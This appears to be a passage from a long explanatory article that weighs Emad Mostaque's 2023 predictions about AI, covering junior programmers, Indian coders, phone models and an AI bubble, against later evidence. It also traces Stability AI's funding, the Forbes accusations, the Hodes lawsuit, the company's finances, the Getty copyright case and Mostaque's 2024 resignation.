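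Young programmers have fared worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that by July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment had held up. Many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, which could explain a fall by itself, so the economists also compared workers in jobs exposed to AI with others at the same company. They still found a relative decline of 13% among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations. A company may have overhired junior programmers in particular, so overhiring could still explain some of the decline. But the pattern fits Mostaque's image of the intern fairly well, since the people who seem to be losing out are the ones who would have done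 an intern's work.

The occupation will almost certainly not disappear by March 2028. About two million Americans held these jobs in 2024, and the bureau expects the larger group to grow by 15% over the following decade. Its projections rely on past trends and could miss a sudden change. Still, someone has to decide what a program is for, and an engineer was in charge of both of the big rewrites.

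### Coders in India

In July 2023 Mostaque gave the UBS analysts a forecast with a much earlier date, saying that outsourced coders in India "up to level three" would be gone in a year or two, "whereas in France, you'll never fire a developer". Business Insider's *A top AI expert says most outsourced coders in India will be* (2023), which credits CNBC with the story, attributes the difference to stronger protection for French workers. India had about five million coders at the time. Mostaque also thought AI would hit hardest in jobs where people work at a computer and nobody ever sees them.

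The two years ended in July 2025, and he was wrong. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, reported about 615,000 employees in June 2023 and 613,000 in June 2025. Infosys went from about 336,000 to 324,000. Not all of these people write code, and a steady total can hide a fall in the hiring of beginners, but there is no sign in these totals of a whole grade of programmers disappearing. Growth did stop at companies that had been adding tens of thousands of people a year, though weak demand from Western clients can explain much of that. Tata Consultancy Services announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its staff, mostly in middle and senior grades rather than the ones Mostaque had picked out.

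### ChatGPT on a phone

Mostaque's predictions about phones were more accurate. In February 2023 he predicted that small models would bring ChatGPT's abilities to smartphones within five years. On 20 March he told Diamandis that this would happen by the end of 2024, with the models running without an internet connection. He may have shortened his estimate because Meta's Llama had leaked in between, and hobbyists were already running its smallest version on laptops.

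In April 2024 Microsoft published the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, on a model with 3.8 billion parameters that ran on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection. It scored 69% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 71% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT when Mostaque spoke. It did much worse on trivia questions, scoring 64% against GPT-3.5's 86%, because a model that small cannot store as many facts. If "ChatGPT-level" means GPT-3.5's general ability, he was roughly right, eight months before his deadline. Business Today's version, that ChatGPT itself would be on every phone without the internet, did not come true, as OpenAI's app still sends users' questions to a data centre.

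### The pandemic, better jobs and the bubble

Mostaque said at Goldman Sachs that AI was "a much bigger disruption than the pandemic", and told the BBC in May that its effect on the economy could also be bigger than the pandemic's. He never said how he would measure this. American unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April 2020, and AI has not caused a rise that sudden.

NDTV's *AI Will Have A "Bigger Economic Impact Than The Pandemic"* (2023) reported that he also expected better jobs to replace the lost ones, because machines would take over menial tasks. The evidence on young programmers makes this harder to believe. Junior work is often dull, but people learn from it how to do senior work, and Mostaque did not explain where else they would learn this.

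In education, he promised everyone a personal tutor "as of this year" and thought AI would solve dyslexia within a few years, which it has not. At the summit he cited a project in refugee camps where 76% of children learned to read and do basic arithmetic in 13 months with adaptive software on tablets. Those 13 months must have begun before ChatGPT came out, so the result is weak evidence for the kind of tutor he described. In medicine, he suggested that AI might spread because insurers would offer lower premiums and charges to patients whose doctors used it, and other doctors would have to follow. He expected personalised films within a couple of years, but by the spring of 2025 AI video tools were making clips of less than a minute.

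The press was also late to report his remark about a bubble. CNBC reported in July that he had told UBS that AI would be "the biggest bubble of all time", and Business Insider's *Even the CEO of a top AI startup thinks that AI will* (2023) repeated it on 19 July. He had already compared AI with the dotcom boom in May, on the 20VC podcast episode *Why the AI Bubble Will Be Bigger Than The Dot Com Bubble* (2023). According to The Decoder, he also said on the UBS call that AI was a possible $1 trillion investment opportunity and was not ready for wide use in places such as banks. The two views are compatible, since investors can pay too much, too early, for something that later proves valuable. He gave no date for the bubble's end, saying only that it "hasn't even started yet".

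## How did his claims about Stability AI compare with its record?

Stability AI owed its start to the kind of investor enthusiasm that Mostaque called a bubble. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) report in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* that the New York hedge fund Coatue first emailed Mostaque about ten days after the company unveiled its image generator in August 2022, and that he had an offer within another ten. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million only weeks before. Coatue agreed to invest at a $500 million valuation, the venture capital firm Lightspeed joined as co-leader, and the valuation was $1 billion when the deal closed on 19 September.

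Former employees said Stability AI did not have much of a plan. One said that for a long time it gave its models away and looked for revenue elsewhere, first in consumer products and then in paid access for developers. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for a company doing such new research to have a defined business strategy so early. According to one person familiar with the matter, by the end of January 2023 Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, had told the company to hire a new chief executive.

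The investors also asked Mostaque to raise more money. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that he was seeking it at a valuation of $4 billion. The company met at least three investment firms, and the computer maker Dell showed interest, but no funding round followed. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque kept promising that a "data room", the confidential documents investors study before buying, would be ready in two weeks, but that it never appeared. Mostaque disputed this, saying that there were no formal talks about a valuation and that existing and strategic investors who asked for the documents received them.

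### The Forbes investigation

On 4 June 2023 Forbes published *The AI Founder Taking Credit For Stable Diffusion's Success Has A History Of Exaggeration*, for which its reporters interviewed more than 30 people. Mostaque answered in a blog post, *On Setting the Record Straight*. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) sets the accusations beside his replies, which vary a good deal in strength.

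Mostaque's defense was strongest against the charge of taking credit for Stable Diffusion. Björn Ommer, whose university group developed the model, told Forbes that Stability had "jumped on this wagon only later on", and Forbes said the company's press releases left out the model's origins. Mostaque answered that Stability had repeatedly called itself a collaborator, alongside Ommer's group and Runway. Its August 2022 launch announcement did credit both. Many people still thought Stability had invented the model, and Mostaque benefited from that.

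Forbes reported that Mostaque had claimed a master's degree from Oxford, which gives its graduates an MA without further study if they apply for one. Mostaque conceded that he "technically" had neither a BA nor an MA because he had never collected his degrees, but said he had now paid £60 to receive them by post.

Forbes also reported that he had claimed an 80% discount from Amazon's cloud business, which rented Stability its chips, and that Amazon had threatened to cut the company off over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. A Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal. Mostaque maintained that the companies had a "strategic business alliance" and blamed the unpaid bills on timing problems, which he said were all resolved by August. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Stability cleared its backlog only after Coatue and Lightspeed had stepped in. If Mostaque meant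 August 2022, the two accounts differ by some weeks, but in both the company had been behind on its payments.

Mostaque claimed in his pitch to investors that Stability had "co-created" Midjourney, a rival image generator. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had made a "very small" donation and nothing more. Mostaque replied only that the two companies had discussed creating it jointly. He had also named UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners. UNESCO knew only of an early COVID data project, and the other three had no record of any partnership. PetaPixel found that his blog post did not address the partnership claims.

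### The co-founder's lawsuit

A month later Cyrus Hodes, who had helped found Stability and had owned 15% of it, sued Mostaque and the company in San Francisco. Hodes accused Mostaque of fraudulently buying his million shares for $100 after leading him to believe the company was essentially worthless. A company spokesperson called the suit "without merit", according to Daily Journal's *Man says he cofounded Stability AI, tricked into selling out for $100* (2023). In October 2023 Stability asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Hodes had "a clear case of seller's remorse", according to Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*.

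The figure of over $500 million in Mollman (2023), *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*, seems to rest on the $4 billion valuation, which no investor ever paid. At the $1 billion valuation that investors did pay, Hodes's 15% stake would have been worth at most $150 million, which is still 1.5 million times the $100 Hodes received.

Hodes took the case to Delaware in January 2024. The judge's *Opinion Addressing Spousal Communications Privilege* (Laster, 2026) describes events as the parties' documents present them, without making findings of fact. Hodes decided to leave in July 2021 because he thought Mostaque was running the company badly. The two men agreed that the company would buy his shares, but Mostaque bought them himself, 800,000 in October 2021 and the rest in May 2022. Hodes alleges that Mostaque told him before the first sale that Stability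 would turn to climate change, and before the second that it would support a non-profit research group. He says Mostaque was meanwhile secretly developing image generation. Hodes alleges that by the second sale, Mostaque had signed a multimillion-dollar computing contract with Amazon, projected profits of $100 million to $200 million, and pitched the technology to investors at a valuation of $100 million.

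The second sale, in May 2022, looks much worse for Mostaque than the first, in October 2021. Stable Diffusion did not exist at the time of the first sale, and Ommer says Stability knew nothing of his group's work when they created it. Ommer's account damaged Mostaque in Forbes but helps him a little here, although Stability might have been paying for other work on images. It does not help him with the second sale. If, a month earlier, Mostaque really had valued the company at $100 million, he was buying shares worth about $3 million for $20. His best defence is that Hodes had asked to leave and had already formed his own low opinion of the company.

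In September 2024 the court dismissed two of Hodes's five claims and let the claims of fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to treat a fellow shareholder fairly) go ahead. A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win. In June 2026 the parties were still arguing over documents. Laster largely sided with Mostaque, who wanted to withhold some text messages with his wife, Zehra Qureshi, a former executive and director of the company.

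### The break with investors

After the Forbes article, relations between Mostaque and his investors cooled, and the company's cash was running down. Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that the cash position surprised it and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before, according to documents that Mathews and Garfinkle reviewed. Lightspeed's representative gave up his role as a board observer that autumn. Coatue left the board on 5 October, which a person familiar with the matter attributed to a conflict over a new investment from the chipmaker Intel.

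On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership demanding that Mostaque step down and the company negotiate a sale. It also asked for details of what the company paid Mostaque, Qureshi and two other executives, and wanted directors from outside management to approve future bonuses. Mostaque said the board had always approved such payments. Another of his backers, Joseph Jacks, blamed Coatue and Lightspeed for trying to push a visionary out of his own company.

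They could not push him out, because he held a majority of the votes. But the press learned of the letter in late November, when Bergen and Metz (2023) reported in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* that the company had explored a sale. It held early talks with several companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts open models and which Coatue had also funded, but those talks apparently ended without a deal.

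In March 2024 Forbes reported that Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of Stable Diffusion's developers, had resigned from Stability. They later founded Black Forest Labs with Patrick Esser, and its Flux image models competed directly with Stability's. Investors valued Black Forest Labs at $3.25 billion in December 2025, not far below the valuation Mostaque had sought for Stability but failed to get.

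### What Stability earned and spent

The public figures for Stability's finances come from Mostaque himself and from journalists with access to leaked documents or unnamed sources. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported the company's monthly spending, along with a post Mostaque had made about revenue and later deleted. Forbes published the company's 2023 projections in March 2024, and The Information reported on the first quarter of 2024.

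| Period | Revenue | Spending | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1.2 million | not given | Mostaque |
| Autumn 2023 | "a fraction" of spending | about $8 million a month | Bloomberg |
| All of 2023, projected | $11 million | $153 million, of which $99 million on computing | Forbes |
| January to March 2024 | under $5 million | over $30 million more than revenue | The Information |

The accounts do not quite agree. The projection for 2023 comes to almost $13 million a month, well above Bloomberg's $8 million. Unpaid bills could explain part of the difference, since a company that puts off paying for its computing spends less cash than it owes. The Information put Stability's outstanding bills at close to $100 million by the spring of 2024. Mostaque wrote in a since-deleted post that the company was on course for $3 million in revenue in November 2023. At that rate, it would have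 taken in $9 million the following quarter, nearly twice what The Information reported.

The company was in trouble on any of these figures. The $101 million it raised in 2022 would have lasted about a year at $8 million a month and about eight months at $13 million, so the crisis came roughly when that money would have run out.

In 2023, Mostaque spoke in interviews of costs of zero. That is close to true only of running a model that users have downloaded, because they supply the computer and the electricity. It was badly wrong about the company, which spent about nine dollars on computing for every dollar it expected to earn. Because Stability gave the model away, most of the people using it paid nothing.

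His claim that Stability could draw on more computing power than Microsoft or Google also conflicts with the record. In 2022 Stability rented about 4,000 A100 chips from Amazon. That year Google used 6,144 of its own chips to train one model, PaLM, and those chips together had about a third more computing power than Stability's. The claim would be more plausible if Mostaque meant the computing power available to a typical research team inside those companies. Even so, Stability was struggling to pay for its rented chips, while Google owned its own.

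Mostaque also said that investors put no pressure on him to commercialise. He could legally ignore them, which may be what he had in mind. But around January 2023, before most of that year's interviews, Coatue asked for a product plan with a timetable, and its partner on the board wanted a new chief executive.

### Copyright

Mostaque defended training on images from the internet as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also offered artists the chance to withdraw their work from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 through a start-up called Spawning. By March 2023, artists and image platforms had withdrawn about 80 million images. An opt-out leaves it to artists to find out about it and act. It also came too late for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on those images.

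Ed Newton-Rex, who ran Stability's audio team, rejected the fair use argument and resigned in November 2023. He pointed out that American courts weigh the effect of copying on the market for the original, and argued that a model able to produce competing songs or pictures plainly harms that market. Mostaque called this an important discussion and referred people to Stability's submission to the US Copyright Office, in which the company argued that training transforms the works it uses. Newton-Rex's team had already trained its Stable Audio model on licensed recordings, which showed that there was an alternative, at least for music.

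In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability over the use of its photographs. The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025. Getty lost on copyright but won a small part of its trade mark claim, because some older versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks (Fairhurst, 2026, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). The judge regarded Stability as the overall winner so far (Hersey, 2025, *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*). Each side had by then spent over £7 million, not much less than Stability's projected revenue for 2023.

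The ruling left open whether Mostaque was right about training. Getty dropped that part of its case near the end of the trial because it had too little evidence that the training took place in Britain. The lawyer Montagnon notes that the judge had it recorded in the court's order that she had not decided the issue. That left a claim about importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model itself was such a copy, but the judge disagreed because the weights do not store the photographs.

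This claim matters particularly for open models, because a company that publishes its weights for download arguably imports them into Britain, while one that keeps them on servers abroad does not. Popple and Acton (2026) report that the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point but refused Stability permission to appeal over the trade marks. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In the United States, where fair use applies, the question Mostaque cared about is still before the courts. In one suit there, the car photography company Evox accuses Stability and others of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

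### Two explanations of his exit

Stability announced on 22 March 2024 that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board. He wrote on X that he would work on the concentration of power in AI, and that nobody would beat "centralized AI" with more centralised AI. His alternative was decentralised AI, meaning systems owned and governed by many parties. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) instead attributes the resignation to quarrels with investors and the loss of senior staff, with the company's financial position as background.

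Both explanations can be true. Mostaque had been arguing for national models and "millions of models" since at least early 2023, so his interest in spreading AI widely predated his departure in March 2024. But he could have pursued that goal at Stability, where the project had begun and where he controlled the votes. His ideals explain what he did next much better than why he left that week, when the company couldn't pay its bills and the loss of his best-known researchers had just become public.

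Investors had no power to fire Mostaque, but they could decline to put in more money, and other investors were unlikely to replace them after Coatue's letter became public. Mostaque came close to admitting the practical reasons for leaving in an email to Mathews and Garfinkle, saying that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and that he had been thinking for a month about leaving. When he explained his departure publicly at the time, he did not mention his growing fear of AI, which was the reason he gave Shapira in 2026.

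His complaint about concentrated power also applied to Stability, where he alone controlled the business even though its models were open. Dan Jeffries, a former adviser, recalled that the only strategy the company ever carried out was Mostaque's, and that he often said "the buck stops with me".

### Stability and Mostaque since 2024

Two executives ran Stability until June 2024, when Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, took over. Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, became executive chairman. Investors including Coatue and Lightspeed put in about $80 million, which suggests that those two had lost faith in Mostaque more than in the technology. Suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt, more than the new investment, and released the company from some $300 million of future commitments.

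Akkaraju turned the company towards film, advertising and music. The director James Cameron joined the board in September 2024, and the advertising group WPP invested the following March. In late 2025 Universal Music and Warner Music agreed to develop tools with Stability, using models trained on licensed material, much as Newton-Rex had wanted. The company still publishes weights, but since July 2024 businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue have needed a paid licence to use its main models.

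Mostaque announced a venture called Schelling AI in 2024 and now runs a company called Intelligent Internet. The company has released open software agents and proposed a digital currency to pay for computing in the public interest. In May 2025 it published II-Medical-8B, a medical model small enough to run on a good laptop, which it made by further training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Mostaque had told No Priors that specialists should build on a shared base model in this way, though he had expected governments to pay for the base.
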